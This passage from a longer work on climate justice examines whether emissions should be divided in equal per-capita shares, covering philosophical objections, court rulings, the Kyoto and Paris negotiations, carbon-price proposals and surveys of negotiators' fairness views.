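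The common-resource argument seems to favour the second calculation, because someone who has already taken more than their share of a resource can't fairly claim an equal share of what remains. But many past emitters are dead, and most did not know they were doing harm. Borders have also moved. For much of the nineteenth century, Austria, Prussia and Russia ruled what is now Poland, and it's unclear which modern state should answer for emissions there. Singer sets past emissions aside for a different reason, which Caney calls "entirely pragmatic". He hoped that doing so would make agreement easier.

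Singer and Teng Fei, a climate-policy researcher in Beijing, compared the options in Project Syndicate's *Fairness and Climate Change* using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. For emissions from 1850 to 2050, equal shares of the whole budget score 0 by definition, equal shares of what remains score about 0.4, and grandfathering scores about 0.7. They proposed that any score up to 0.4 should count as fair, and admitted that the precise number was somewhat arbitrary. This limit allows both versions of equal shares and excludes grandfathering, so it is unlikely to persuade anyone who doubts that emissions should be equal. States that accepted the range would still have to agree on a point within it.

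### Unequal needs and other goods

Caney points out that people's basic needs for emissions differ, so equal shares can't be defended on the ground that everyone's needs are the same. Some people need more fuel to keep warm, some depend on electrical medical equipment, and some need more transport because of a disability.

A defender of equal shares can reply that it would be easier to give people with greater needs money than extra permits. An authority that adjusted permits to needs would have to know what each person already had and how much an extra tonne would help them. People with low needs could also sell permits to people with high needs. But trade alone doesn't solve the problem, since a poor person in a cold climate would have to pay for warmth that others get free. Trade could also leave poor countries short of permits if their governments sold too many, so some advocates would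 ban the sale of permits needed for subsistence.

If money can make up for unequal needs, it isn't clear why emission permits should be equal at all. Caney is himself an egalitarian about global justice, but he thinks equality applies to people's overall shares of goods, not to each good separately. Nobody proposes equal shares of petrol or hospital beds. Emissions matter to people because of the heat, food and travel they make possible, which other sources of energy can often provide. Someone with cheap hydroelectric power may have less use for permits than someone who depends on coal.

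Defenders have two main answers. One is that negotiators can't settle all of global justice at once, so they should deal with emissions separately. That may well be sensible, but it defends equal shares as a manageable rule without showing that anyone is owed them. The second, more principled answer comes from McLaughlin, who argues in *Global egalitarianism and climate change* that equal shares can express what he calls the Fair Share View of historical responsibility for climate change. To say that a country has used too much of the atmosphere, we need some idea of how much it was entitled to use, and an equal share for each inhabitant provides one.

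I find the objection convincing against a right to the same number of tonnes, but it does little to justify larger shares for rich countries. If everyone's overall share should be equal, people who already have more of most other goods should usually get fewer permits.

### Shares held by governments

In practice the permits would go to governments. Caney notes that advocates disagree about whether the basic right belongs to individuals or to states. If it belongs to individuals, a state holds their shares only on their behalf, and a government that sells the permits and keeps the money wrongs its own citizens. That wouldn't entitle other countries to the permits, just as a trustee's dishonesty doesn't entitle the neighbours to a child's inheritance. But dividing permits among states by population may do nothing for equality between people. Paying each person directly would come closer to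 that equality, though many governments would refuse to allow it.

Critics also worry that the rule rewards population growth. If a state of 100 people in a world of 1,000 grows to 200 while the population elsewhere stays the same, its share rises from 10 per cent to about 18 per cent. Each inhabitant's share falls by only 9 per cent, because the reduction is spread across everyone in the world, most of whom live in other states.

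Negotiators could avoid rewarding population growth by fixing the population figures at an agreed date. Singer prefers to use the United Nations' projections for 2050, so that countries with many young people don't lose out and no country gains by growing faster than expected. Both solutions depart from strict equality, because people the figures leave out don't increase their country's share. Few parents would have children to increase a national quota, so the incentive is probably weak. The objection mainly shows that "equal per person" requires a decision about which persons to count.

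### Permits as income

In *Should Greenhouse Gas Permits Be Allocated on a Per Capita Basis?* (2009), the law professors Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein object that equal shares are a bad way to help the poor and that rich states won't accept them.

Tradable permits are effectively money. If everyone gets permits for 4 tonnes and a tonne sells for $50, each person's permits are worth $200. Someone who emits 14 tonnes must spend $500 on extra permits, while someone who emits 2 tonnes can earn $100 by selling spare ones. Applied across countries, this would move very large sums from rich to poor. Yet a person living on $1 a day gets the same $200 as a person living on $100 a day, and the allocation isn't adjusted for how much climate change will hurt each country. Sending cash to the poorest people would be a better way to reduce poverty.

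The objection is sound if the purpose is redistribution, but someone who believes in an entitlement would deny that the payments are aid. If each person already owns 4 tonnes, the buyer is paying to use another person's property, just as a tenant owes rent whether or not the landlord is poor. Posner and Sunstein start from current emissions, so any payment looks like a transfer, while their opponents start from equal shares. How efficiently the payments redistribute money doesn't determine which starting point is right.

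Their second point doesn't bear on the entitlement either, since a valid claim can still fall outside the bargaining range. Posner and David Weisbach went further in *Climate Change Justice* (2010), arguing that insisting on per-capita shares would prevent any agreement. No climate treaty has adopted per-capita shares as its rule.

### A Lockean claim for past users

Luc Bovens defends a limited version of grandfathering, which most philosophers treat as a concession to the powerful, in *A Lockean Defense of Grandfathering Emission Rights* (2011). On Locke's theory, people can gain a claim to part of a common resource by putting it to productive use while there is enough for everyone. The atmosphere long seemed to be such a resource, and people built factories, houses and cities that depended on emitting. Once the atmosphere's capacity to absorb emissions became scarce, their claims had to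 shrink, but Bovens argues that this doesn't mean they disappeared, so past use should have some weight in the division.

Emitters' claim from past use is weak partly because they worked on their factories and not on the atmosphere, which their use made worse. The claim is also harder to defend for emissions after about 1990, because governments knew by then that the atmosphere's capacity was limited. Emitters still have a claim based on reasonable expectations, like the Illinois tenant who has bought machinery in the belief that the local crop share will continue. It would be unfair, for example, to expect someone with an oil-heated house to replace the heating overnight.

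Such a claim justifies time to adjust and perhaps help with the cost. It doesn't justify a permanently larger share, because the house and the factory will eventually wear out. Contraction and convergence, a scheme that Aubrey Meyer promoted, is one way to reflect this. Total emissions fall while each state's share of them moves gradually from its current share to its share of population. In a simple version, a state's share is (1 − *w*)*e* + *wp*, where *e* is its share of current emissions, *p* is its share of population and *w* rises from 0 to 1. A state with 20 per cent of emissions and 5 per cent of the people would have 12.5 per cent when *w* is 0.5. Bovens's argument supports starting with a low *w*, but doesn't set a date by which *w* must reach 1.

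### Per-capita budgets in court

Courts have used equal per-capita calculations to judge whether a state's climate policy is adequate, but the leading rulings do not recognise a right to an equal share.

In 2021, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered an estimate by the government's environmental advisers, who had calculated a national budget of 6.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020 based on the country's share of world population. Germany's legal targets would have let it use most of this budget by 2030. The court took the estimate seriously but stressed that the size of the budget and its fair division were uncertain, and it didn't strike down the targets for exceeding the budget. It found the law unconstitutional because the plans for reductions after 2030 were too vague, which threatened to push severe restrictions onto younger people.

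The European Court of Human Rights went a little further in *KlimaSeniorinnen* (2024), a case brought by an association of older Swiss women. It held that Switzerland had violated the right to respect for private and family life, partly because it had not set a carbon budget or otherwise quantified its emissions limits. The court noted an estimate that Swiss policy allowed more emissions than "even" equal per-capita shares would permit. The word "even" suggests the judges saw equal shares as a lenient test for a rich country, since equal shares ignore its past emissions and ability to pay. But the court used the estimate only as evidence. It required states to quantify their limits and let them choose the method, so it neither made per-capita budgets compulsory nor held that individuals have a right to equal emissions.

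In July 2025 the International Court of Justice issued an advisory opinion on states' climate obligations, which is not binding but carries considerable legal weight. The court said that national climate plans must reflect each state's highest possible ambition, and that the standard for judging them varies with historical emissions, level of development and national circumstances. Critics say the simple per-capita rule leaves out these factors, among others. The court gave no formula for combining them and did not endorse equal per-capita shares.

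The European court's use of the estimate resembles Singer's (2006) argument in *Ethics and Climate Change* that industrialised countries should do much more under any plausible principle. A judge or a philosopher can reach that conclusion without deciding that equal shares are correct.

### Found and produced resources

The case for equal shares of the atmosphere could apply to another resource only if that resource is scarce, so that one person's use leaves less for others, and nobody has a better claim to it through need, agreement or earlier use. There must also be a good reason to divide it separately from other goods. Most importantly, people must have found it rather than made it, because those who make something usually have a claim to it that others lack.

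Megan Blomfield pointed out in 2013 that forests and soils absorb much of what people emit, and that many of them lie within national borders and exist in their present form because communities have looked after them. A country with large forests might therefore claim more than an equal share of emissions. Chris Armstrong replied that a community's claim to its forest need not include the forest's capacity to absorb carbon, since outsiders can use that capacity without cutting down trees or keeping anyone out. A community that gives up farming or timber to preserve its forest does have a good claim to compensation, because that claim rests on what people have done rather than on what was there already.

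For other resources, too, the value of the resource itself can be separated from the cost of extracting it. If ore from the seabed sells for $100 and costs $70 to extract, including a normal profit, the miner has a claim to the $70, and the common-resource argument applies only to the other $30. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea calls the minerals of the deep seabed the common heritage of mankind, but it requires states to share the benefits equitably, which need not mean equally per person.

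Most of the value of computer chips comes from research, investment and skilled work, and only a small part from raw materials. An argument for equal per-capita shares of training compute therefore can't rely on the premise, used for the atmosphere, that nobody made the thing being divided. Its advocates could instead say that they are dividing permission to create a risk that everyone bears, and that no one has a better claim to that permission than anyone else. They would then have to explain why people who bear a risk equally are owed equal rights to create it, rather than protection from it or a share of the benefits.

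The claim to an equal share of the atmosphere holds in a modest form. Anyone who uses much more than an equal share of a scarce resource that nobody made owes the others a justification, whether or not they are negotiating. Need can justify a larger share, and existing investments can justify one temporarily, but wealth and habit can't. This rules out permanent grandfathering, in which rich countries keep larger shares because of their past emissions, but it doesn't settle the starting date, the population figures or the exact number of tonnes. On those questions, the appeal of a simple per-capita formula comes more from its convenience than from any right.

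## Per-capita shares, percentage cuts and a common carbon price in the climate talks

If equal per-capita shares appeal mainly because they are convenient, they should have helped climate negotiators agree. Campaigners and some governments have promoted them since the 1990s, but no climate treaty has adopted them. Negotiators have also turned down other simple rules, including the same percentage cut for every rich country and a single global carbon price. These rules would have distributed the costs very differently, so comparing them helps explain why per-capita shares failed.

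### Contraction and Convergence

The best-known per-capita plan is Contraction and Convergence, a gradual move to emission shares based on population. Aubrey Meyer promoted it through the Global Commons Institute, a small London organisation he helped to found. Meyer and Hildyard (1997) describe three steps in *Climate and Equity after Kyoto*. States first agree on a ceiling for the atmospheric carbon dioxide concentration. They then set annual world emissions budgets that will keep the concentration below that ceiling. Finally, they choose a date by which every state will have the same allowance per person. States may trade allowances along the way.

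With a ceiling of 450 parts per million and convergence in 2030, each person's allowance in that year would be about one tonne of carbon. Britain would have to cut its emissions by half and the United States by 77 per cent. China could increase its emissions by up to 41 per cent, and Bangladesh could emit more than 24 times as much as before.

These figures depend heavily on the convergence date, which the plan leaves to negotiation. Take a state with 20 per cent of the world's emissions and 5 per cent of its people, and suppose for simplicity that world emissions stay at 100 units a year. Over 60 years, the state would get 300 units if equal shares applied immediately, 525 if its share fell steadily for 30 years and then stayed at 5 per cent, and 750 if the decline took all 60 years. States could therefore agree that everyone should eventually have equal shares and still disagree about much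 of what each state would get.

### Who supported it

The Africa Group, the bloc of African states at the climate talks, had taken up Contraction and Convergence by 1997. According to Meyer and Hildyard, leading Chinese and Indian negotiators also supported the principle of per-capita limits. The plan came up at the end of the Kyoto conference that December, during an argument about emissions trading. India proposed wording about entitlements, and the Africa Group's speaker asked to add Contraction and Convergence, arguing that states could not sensibly trade before they had agreed what each was entitled to. The American delegate replied that these were "elements for the future", perhaps for a later agreement. The transcript appears in Meyer's (2008) collection of campaign material, *The Economics of Climate Change*.

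After Kyoto, the plan gained some support in rich countries. Down To Earth's *A musician's yantra* reports that the British environment minister, Michael Meacher, welcomed it in May 1998. In 2000 Britain's Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution recommended it to the government. The commission thought that applying equal shares at once would seriously damage rich economies, so it favoured a gradual transition. Britain would have to cut its emissions by almost 60 per cent by 2050 if shares converged that year under a ceiling of 550 parts per million. The commission also suggested a cut-off date for counting populations and extra allowances for very hot or cold countries.

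The Africa Group formally proposed the plan again in Nairobi in 2006, according to the New Zealand news site Scoop. Angela Merkel, then Germany's chancellor, said that emissions per person in emerging economies would eventually meet those in industrialised countries. The Garnaut Climate Change Review, an Australian government inquiry, noted that India had promoted the per-capita approach (*C&C in Garnaut Report*).

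Self-interest doesn't easily explain the support in Britain and Germany, since both countries would have had to make deep cuts. But supporters gave up little by endorsing equal shares at some distant date. When a parliamentary committee urged the British government to endorse Contraction and Convergence or something similar, ministers said they would support any method that everyone found fair and acceptable. In reply to a public petition, the government called it "premature" to commit to a particular framework.

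At Kyoto, developing countries, including India and China, made it clear that they would accept no limits on their emissions, per-capita or otherwise. The interests of India and China have since diverged. Under equal annual shares per person, China would now have to buy permits, while India could sell them because its emissions per person remain well below the world average. China would do better if equal shares applied to all emissions since some early date, because much of the growth in its emissions is recent.

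In 2011, experts from Brazil, South Africa, India and China published *Equitable Access to Sustainable Development*. In the World Economic Forum's *How do we share the costs of climate change?* (2015), the economist Lucas Bretschger describes their proposal as an equal carbon budget for each person, regardless of current emissions. The experts presented it as a contribution to scientific knowledge, and the four governments did not turn it into a rule that other states accepted.

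### A flat percentage cut

At Kyoto, negotiators were deciding only what industrialised countries would do, because they had agreed in Berlin in 1995 to add no new commitments for developing countries. The simplest proposal was for every industrialised country to cut its emissions by the same percentage from 1990 levels.

A flat percentage cut is a form of grandfathering. If one country emits 100 units and another 10, and both cut by 15 per cent, the first still emits ten times as much as the second (85 units against 8.5). Yet the G-77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, proposed such a cut for rich countries. They saw it as an obligation, not as a concession that rich countries had a right to larger shares, and during the drafting they resisted any term that might imply a right to emit.

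A paper by the convention's secretariat, UNFCCC (1996), had already identified two camps, one in favour of a flat rate and the other in favour of different targets for different countries. Supporters of a flat rate managed to combine their proposals into a single text. Supporters of different targets could not, because each had its own formula:

- Australia wanted weaker targets for countries with fast-growing populations and economies, or with exports that depended heavily on fossil fuels.
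- Norway and Iceland wanted to consider income per person, emissions per person, emissions per unit of national income and the share of renewable energy.
- Switzerland wanted to use emissions per person.
- Japan would have let each country choose between a target for emissions per person and one for total emissions.
- Brazil wanted to use each country's contribution to the rising concentration of greenhouse gases.

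Some of these formulas clearly suited the countries that proposed them. Australia exports a great deal of coal, and Norway and Iceland, which get most of their electricity from renewable sources, proposed weaker targets for countries that use a lot of renewable energy.

The flat rate was simpler, but its supporters didn't agree on the percentage. An alliance of small island states wanted a 20 per cent cut in carbon dioxide by 2005, the European Union wanted a 15 per cent cut in three gases by 2010, and the United States wanted only to return to 1990 levels by around 2010. The EU also initially planned to divide its own target unequally, with Luxembourg cutting emissions by 30 per cent while Portugal could increase them by 40 per cent. EU negotiators said that the difficulty of reaching this deal among 15 members showed why a larger group should have a flat rate. Australia responded by proposing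 the same range of targets for all industrialised countries.

### How Kyoto got its targets

By the second week of the conference, Raúl Estrada-Oyuela, the Argentine diplomat who chaired the negotiations, had concluded that countries would not accept a single rate or a formula. He gave them until three o'clock on 9 December to send him their numbers. When no new official figures arrived, he issued his own list, based on earlier pledges and what he had heard about each government's position. The table compares his list with some of the targets countries had proposed and those they finally accepted. The early proposals covered different sets of gases, so they are only roughly comparable with the other figures.

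| Party | Earlier proposal | Chairman's list | Final target |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | −15% | −8% | −8% |
| United States | 0% | −5% | −7% |
| Canada | −3% | −5% | −6% |
| New Zealand | −5% | 0% | 0% |
| Russia | 0% | −5% | 0% |
| Australia | No formal figure | +5% | +8% |
| Iceland | No formal figure | +10% | +10% |

Several delegations objected to their figures, and Estrada left the column blank in the next draft. Near the end of the final session, he invited countries to bring their numbers to the podium. The secretariat copied them into the treaty, and the conference adopted them almost without comment.

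The final targets were thus a form of pledging. Depledge (2022), in *The "top-down" Kyoto Protocol?*, argues that describing them as imposed from above misrepresents what happened. But Estrada's list seems to have influenced the pledges, since 32 of the 41 parties ended up with the figure he had given them. His role resembled that of the mediator in Schelling's question about the finder's reward, whose suggestion all the players followed. Estrada had chosen 8 per cent for the EU because it was roughly halfway between the EU's proposal and the American one.

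The figure of 32 probably overstates his influence. Many of these parties were EU members, or neighbours to which he had given the EU's target, so their choices were not independent. He had also tried to predict what each government would accept. If a country took his figure, that might mean only that he had predicted correctly.

The targets also show why a flat rate was so hard to agree on. If Iceland really would accept nothing stricter than a 10 per cent increase, a single rate acceptable to every country would have let them all increase their emissions by 10 per cent. Negotiators gave up the common rule and got cuts from the countries willing to make them.

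### The case for a single carbon price

Cramton, Ockenfels and Stoft (2015), in *An International Carbon-Price Commitment Promotes Cooperation*, draw a different lesson from Kyoto. They think negotiators were right to look for a common rule, but that it should have covered price rather than quantities. They propose that states agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions. Each state could charge it through a tax, tradable permits or a mixture, and would keep the revenue. Others would check compliance by dividing the state's carbon revenue by its emissions.

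A common commitment changes what each country has reason to want. Suppose there are ten identical countries. Each dollar on a country's carbon price cuts its emissions by one unit, and each unit cut anywhere is worth $4 to every country. Each further cut is more expensive than the last, so a price of *p* dollars costs a country *p*²/2. A country acting alone gains 4*p* − *p*²/2, which is largest at a price of $4. If all ten adopt the same price, each gains 40*p* − *p*²/2, which is largest at $40. Each country is willing to pay much more because its commitment brings in the other nine.

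In this example, an agreement to cut emissions by 40 units each would work just as well. The argument for a price therefore depends on how real countries differ. The same percentage cut can be easy for a country whose industry is shrinking and very hard for one that is growing fast, and there is no obvious way to adjust for this. Cramton and colleagues say nearly everyone agrees that a common price should be the same for all, which makes it a natural focal point in Schelling's sense. The economist Martin Weitzman, on whose work they draw, likewise thought states could negotiate one price more easily than many quotas.

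A price also carries less risk than a cap. Suppose a country expects to emit 100 million tonnes and accepts a cap of 90 million. Its economy then grows faster than expected, which would raise emissions to 110 million. If a carbon price of $20 a tonne cuts this by a tenth, to 99 million, the country still has to buy permits for 9 million tonnes, at a cost of $180 million. Under a price commitment, it would charge the same $20 a tonne and would not have to buy permits. Fast-growing countries such as India and China therefore have more reason to accept a common price than a cap.

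However, the agreement Cramton and colleagues describe is mostly among economists. For a uniform price to be a focal point in the talks, governments would have to expect each other to settle on it, and their paper contains little evidence that governments do. Governments would also have to choose the level of the price, and $20 is no more obvious than $40. To choose the level, Cramton and colleagues suggest that each state should name the highest price it would accept. The group would then adopt the highest price acceptable to states with, say, 70 per cent of emissions, and the rest could stay out.

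### The return of the per-capita dispute

The main objection to a common price is that it moves the dispute to payments between countries. Poor countries would want help with the cost, and Cramton and colleagues accept that deciding who pays whom is still "crucial and difficult". In what they suggest is the simplest formula, a country with emissions per person above the world average pays into a fund in proportion to the excess, and a country below the average receives money in proportion to the shortfall.

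If a country emits *E* tonnes and has *N* people, and the world average is *a* tonnes per person, it pays *G* × (*E* − *Na*), where *G* is an amount per tonne that states must negotiate. A country of 100 million people who emit 10 tonnes each, when the world average is 5, has an excess of 500 million tonnes, so it pays $1 billion if *G* is $2. Under equal per-capita permits, the same country would have to buy permits for those 500 million tonnes, which would cost $10 billion at a carbon price of $20 per tonne.

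The two schemes use the same formula and differ only in the payment per tonne. If *G* equals the carbon price, the fund transfers as much money as equal per-capita permits would. If *G* is zero, the result is the same as giving each country free permits to cover what it still emits at the common price. States that disagree about permits would have the same reasons to disagree about *G*.

The price proposal lets states agree on how much effort to make without completely settling this dispute. A poor country may accept a small payment because it keeps its own carbon revenue. Cramton and colleagues estimate that a price of $20 would cost India only about $2 billion a year if its emissions fell by a tenth. But a uniform price does not resolve the argument about who owes what to whom.

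Bretschger tries to find a compromise. He compares three rules for setting a country's carbon budget per person. Under the equal budget, every country gets the same amount per person, whatever its current emissions. Under a uniform tax, the budget is proportional to current emissions per person. Under his own rule, it is proportional to the fourth root of those emissions. If one country emits 16 tonnes per person and another emits 1, the ratio of their allowances per person is 1 to 1 under the equal budget, 16 to 1 under the tax and 2 to 1 under Bretschger's rule. He points out that low emitters prefer the equal budget and high emitters prefer the tax.

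He gets the exponent by combining four principles of fairness and weighting them equally, because he sees no sufficient reason to weight them differently. This applies a presumption of equality to principles instead of people. Someone who disputes the list of principles or their weights will get another exponent, so the compromise is not much easier to defend as a stopping place than the numbers on either side of it.

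### Schelling on quotas and the Marshall Plan

Schelling did not think states could agree on a formula for sharing emissions, although his theory might seem to recommend a conspicuous one. In *What Makes Greenhouse Sense?* (2005), he explains why he refused to sign a statement in which some 2,000 American economists called for tradable national quotas.

One reason was that nobody knew how much there was to divide. Estimates of acceptable emissions over the coming century ranged from 500 billion to 2,000 billion tons. At $20 a ton, even the lower total would be worth $10 trillion, and almost 200 countries had no agreed criteria for dividing it. Some wanted equal emissions per person, while developing countries demanded the right to catch up with rich ones, either per person or per unit of national income.

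He also doubted that quotas would last. A sensible path might let emissions rise for decades before they fell, so it would be almost impossible to tell whether a country was on course. States would have to renegotiate quotas as estimates changed, and a country that sold part of its quota would reveal that it had received too much. He could not imagine other states imposing severe penalties on the United States. Even the European Union, which is far more tightly organised than any climate regime is likely to be, had failed to penalise France and Germany when they broke its rule on budget deficits.

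Schelling, who had worked on the Marshall Plan, proposed its division of American aid to Europe after the Second World War as a better model. The United States made the first division itself and then asked the recipients to negotiate the next ones, in which more aid for one country meant less for the rest. Each government submitted detailed accounts of its needs, down to livestock numbers and railway repairs, and revised its claims after questioning by officials from the other governments.

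The governments never adopted a formula, though they developed a sense of which considerations were relevant. When they were close to agreement, the secretary general of the organisation running the process and the representative of Belgium, which was not asking for aid, proposed a division together, and the others promptly accepted it. NATO members shared out their military burdens in 1951 and 1952 in much the same way, with three officials making the final proposal.

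Schelling admired the process of argument and accommodation. He doesn't describe the final proposals as focal points in this essay, but they fit his earlier theory well. After months of questioning, every government knew roughly what the others could accept, and a proposal from respected officials gave them a point to settle on. Estrada's list at Kyoto worked in a similar way, after much less scrutiny and with weaker results.

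Schelling recognised that the Marshall Plan is of limited use as a comparison for climate talks. The United States paid for the plan and insisted that the recipients agree on how to divide the aid, but climate talks have no outside donor to do this. The European governments were also dividing a gift, so almost any share was better than none. States negotiating a climate treaty are dividing a cost, and a state can often do better by letting others pay.

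Schelling thought states should promise actions, as NATO members did when they agreed to raise troops and buy equipment, because no state can be sure which actions will produce a given level of emissions ten years later. Cramton and colleagues partly share this preference, because a government controls its carbon price much more directly than its total emissions.

### Self-chosen pledges from Paris to 2026

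In 2013 the United States told other governments that it was "hard to imagine agreement on any formula or criteria" for deciding contributions. The 2015 Paris Agreement contains no such formula. Each state chooses its own target and explains why it considers that target fair, and other states review it. *Politicization conflicts in global climate governance* notes that countries also set their own targets at Kyoto. The Paris Agreement made this the official method and extended it to developing countries, but did not make the targets legally binding.

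Cramton and colleagues argue that letting each state choose its own pledge gives up the main benefit of a common commitment. A state that raises its pledge has no assurance that others will do the same, so the system depends on states willing to act whatever the others do. But almost every state was able to join, because none had to accept another's idea of a fair share.

Campaigners who want rich countries to do more still use formulas to judge the pledges, but many have replaced equal shares per person with other principles. Hahnel, in *A New Idea as COP30 Approaches* (2025), recommends a calculator that assigns each country a fair share of the effort according to its past emissions and its ability to pay, leaving out people below a poverty line. He gives the two factors equal weight and counts emissions from 1990. On these assumptions, the latest American pledge fell short by 16.1 tonnes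 per person and the EU's by 9, while South Africa's slightly exceeded its fair share. Hahnel says other weights would rarely change the results much.

The UN climate conference in Belém, Brazil, in November 2025 kept the Paris Agreement's system of self-chosen pledges and adopted no rule for dividing emissions. The next conference, due to open in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, will be held under the same agreement. The United States left the agreement in January 2026.

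### Why per-capita equality did not produce agreement

Equal per-capita shares, if applied quickly, were almost certainly outside the bargaining range. The United States could do without a treaty, and a 77 per cent cut by 2030 would have cost it far more than the 7 per cent cut it accepted at Kyoto but never ratified. In July 1997 the US Senate had voted 95–0 against signing any treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. Meyer claimed that this vote amounted to a demand for Contraction and Convergence, because he thought no other plan could limit everyone's emissions on the same basis. But his argument addresses only the senators' first condition, and Schelling suspected that some of them wanted a polite way to get rid of the treaty.

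A slower transition would have been easier to accept. In the earlier example, convergence over a century would reduce the state's share by only 0.15 percentage points a year. But once equal shares are a distant goal, the convergence date determines much of what each state gets, and no date is obvious. Meyer and Hildyard used 2030 in their example and the Royal Commission used 2050. A state that had given up 2030 for 2050 would find it hard to explain why it could not also accept 2070. Negotiators could make the plan acceptable only by slowing the transition, and the plan would then lose the obviousness that might have made it a focal point.

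Competition from other rules was probably a smaller reason that equal per-capita shares failed. A flat percentage cut was more prominent at Kyoto, where negotiators were already measuring emissions against 1990 levels, and it failed too. Even without a rival proposal, the United States would have had little reason to accept immediate per-capita equality.

The 1990 baseline is a better example of a successful focal point. Canada, Norway and Iceland were open to other baselines, and Japan tried to introduce 1995. But states already used 1990 under the 1992 climate convention, and Estrada did not want to reopen one of the few questions on which they broadly agreed. The treaty kept 1990 for the main gases and allowed 1995 only for three industrial gases. Countries could accept 1990 because they could still adjust their percentage targets.

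Per-capita equality came closest to being a focal point as a long-term goal. Merkel and the Royal Commission both expected any lasting agreement to end in equal per-capita shares, although their countries had nothing to gain from them. There is no similar evidence that governments expected each other to settle on equal shares for their next set of targets. The evidence is incomplete because the Kyoto talks excluded limits on developing countries from the start, so they never tested a worldwide per-capita rule. But in the three decades since Berlin, the states that would have had to make the largest cuts never agreed to negotiate on a per-capita basis.

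## Which division rules negotiators, citizens and experimental players choose on climate

Equal per-capita shares failed in the climate talks, but that doesn't show whether the people involved think such shares are fair. Researchers have asked climate negotiators and members of the public which rules they support, and have had groups of students share the cost of averting a simulated disaster. The best evidence that people think a rule is fair is that they support it even though it would cost their own country money.

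### What negotiators expected of each other

For *On the Self-serving Use of Equity Principles in International Climate Negotiations*, Lange, Löschel and colleagues emailed a questionnaire in 2004 to 1,695 people involved in climate policy, whose addresses they found in UN documents. They received 230 replies. The questionnaire described four main rules. Equal per-capita shares and equal percentage cuts both divide emission permits. "Polluter pays" and "ability to pay" divide the world's cost of cutting emissions, the first in proportion to each country's emissions and the second in proportion to its income.

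Respondents chose the rule they thought would matter most to each of four parties over the next 20 years, so their answers show how people in the talks saw each other's positions. The researchers also projected each party's population, income, emissions and costs for 2020. The table shows what each rule would cost each party on these projections, at a carbon price of $40 per tonne of carbon, and the percentage of respondents who thought the party would put that rule first.

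| Party | Equal per-capita shares | Equal percentage cuts | Polluter pays | Ability to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | $26bn; 12% | $3.1bn; 22% | $2.1bn; 55% | $2.7bn; 11% |
| G-77 and China | Gain of $110bn; 38% | $6.0bn; 8% | $7.9bn; 23% | $8.0bn; 31% |
| Russia | $14bn; 8% | $0.6bn; 44% | $0.9bn; 22% | $0.6bn; 26% |
| United States | $62bn; 18% | $3.8bn; 53% | $3.4bn; 24% | $3.0bn; 6% |

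The per-capita rule has much larger effects than the others because it divides permits worth about $360 billion. The United States, with 4.5 per cent of the world's people, would get permits for 401 million tonnes but still emit 1,880 million. It would have to spend $59 billion on permits to cover the difference and another $3 billion on cutting its own emissions. The last two rules divide only the $16 billion cost of cutting emissions, so no country pays very much.

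The expected positions broadly follow these costs. Per-capita shares were the most common answer only for the developing countries, which would gain from them, and most respondents expected the United States to prefer equal percentage cuts. But three times as many respondents expected the United States to put per-capita shares first as expected it to choose ability to pay, although per-capita shares would cost it 20 times as much. Respondents also expected developing countries to prefer both cost-sharing rules to the slightly cheaper percentage cuts. Lange and colleagues suggest that some people had past emissions in mind, which would reduce the developing countries' bill under "polluter pays", or didn't take these countries' future growth into account.

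Respondents from different regions also disagreed about what developing countries wanted. Among EU respondents, 48 per cent thought the G-77 and China would put per-capita shares first, but only 23 per cent of respondents from the G-77 and China thought so. Per-capita shares could hardly serve as a focal point when negotiators disagreed about who wanted them.

### Supporting a rule that gives you less

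A party may have a selfish reason to support a rule that is bad for it. Lange and colleagues show this with a model in which fairness arguments shift bargaining power. Suppose three parties are dividing the gains from an agreement. Bargaining power alone would give them 60, 30 and 10 per cent, while a proposed fairness rule would give them 10, 25 and 65 per cent.

In the model, an argument for the rule pulls the outcome towards these shares, and the pull is stronger on parties that are further from theirs. The first party is so far above its share that it loses most of the contest. If the rule carries only a little weight, then for every percentage point the first party loses, the second gains about 0.44 points and the third gains 0.56. The second party therefore gains from supporting a rule that would reduce its own share from 30 to 25 per cent if fully applied.

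A government that supports a rule that seems to go against its interests might believe in the rule, or it might expect the rule to hurt its rivals more. The second explanation could apply to the EU, whose emissions per person were above the world average but well below those of the United States. Arguing for per-capita shares might improve the EU's position as long as nobody applied the rule in full. Of the respondents, 53 per cent thought the EU strongly favoured exempting poor countries from cuts, compared with 30 per cent for the United States. An exemption would cost the EU money, but it would cost the United States and Russia much more.

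This strategy doesn't work with only two parties, because one party's loss is the other's gain. In the model, each should therefore support only rules that give it more than it would otherwise get.

### Deliberate and unconscious bias

Respondents often attributed other countries' positions to self-interest. Asked why each party favoured its preferred rule, 94 per cent said material self-interest was important for the United States, 89 per cent for Russia and 86 per cent for the G-77 and China. For the EU, 63 per cent said the same, and 88 per cent thought the European public's concern for fairness was important.

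Respondents judged their own side more kindly. Of the EU respondents, 52 per cent said self-interest was important to the EU's choice, compared with 71 per cent of respondents from the G-77 and China. When asked about the choice made by the G-77 and China, 97 per cent of EU respondents said self-interest was important, compared with 75 per cent of the group's own respondents. *On the Self-interested Use of Equity in International Climate Negotiations* (Lange, Löschel and colleagues, 2009), a later analysis of the survey, found that respondents also attributed better motives to countries that supported the rule they themselves favoured.

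Negotiators might choose convenient principles cynically, or they might sincerely come to believe whatever helps them. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues tested for sincere bias in a 1995 experiment, *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*. Pairs of people negotiated a settlement in a lawsuit, using documents from a real traffic accident. Of the pairs who learned which side they were on before reading the documents, 28 per cent failed to settle, compared with 6 per cent of those who learned it afterwards. Both groups had the same facts and reasons to bargain hard, so the difference suggests that knowing their role changed how people read the evidence.

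Other experiments, including Gächter and Riedl's on claims that exceed the money available, have found less unconscious bias. The climate survey can't distinguish cynical negotiators from sincerely biased ones, because both would support the same rule. The distinction matters in bargaining because a cynic knows the other side has a case and may drop the argument for a good enough offer, while someone who sincerely feels cheated may prefer no deal.

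### What negotiators said they preferred

The 2004 questionnaire also asked respondents for their own views. Lange, Vogt and Ziegler (2006) analysed these separately in *On the Importance of Equity in International Climate Policy*. The most widely accepted principles were "polluter pays" and an exemption for poor countries. Respondents often favoured principles that would benefit their own countries. People from richer countries were less keen on "polluter pays" and ability to pay, and people from poorer countries were keener on the exemption. But for the long run, people from richer countries favoured equal per-capita shares more than people from poorer countries did.

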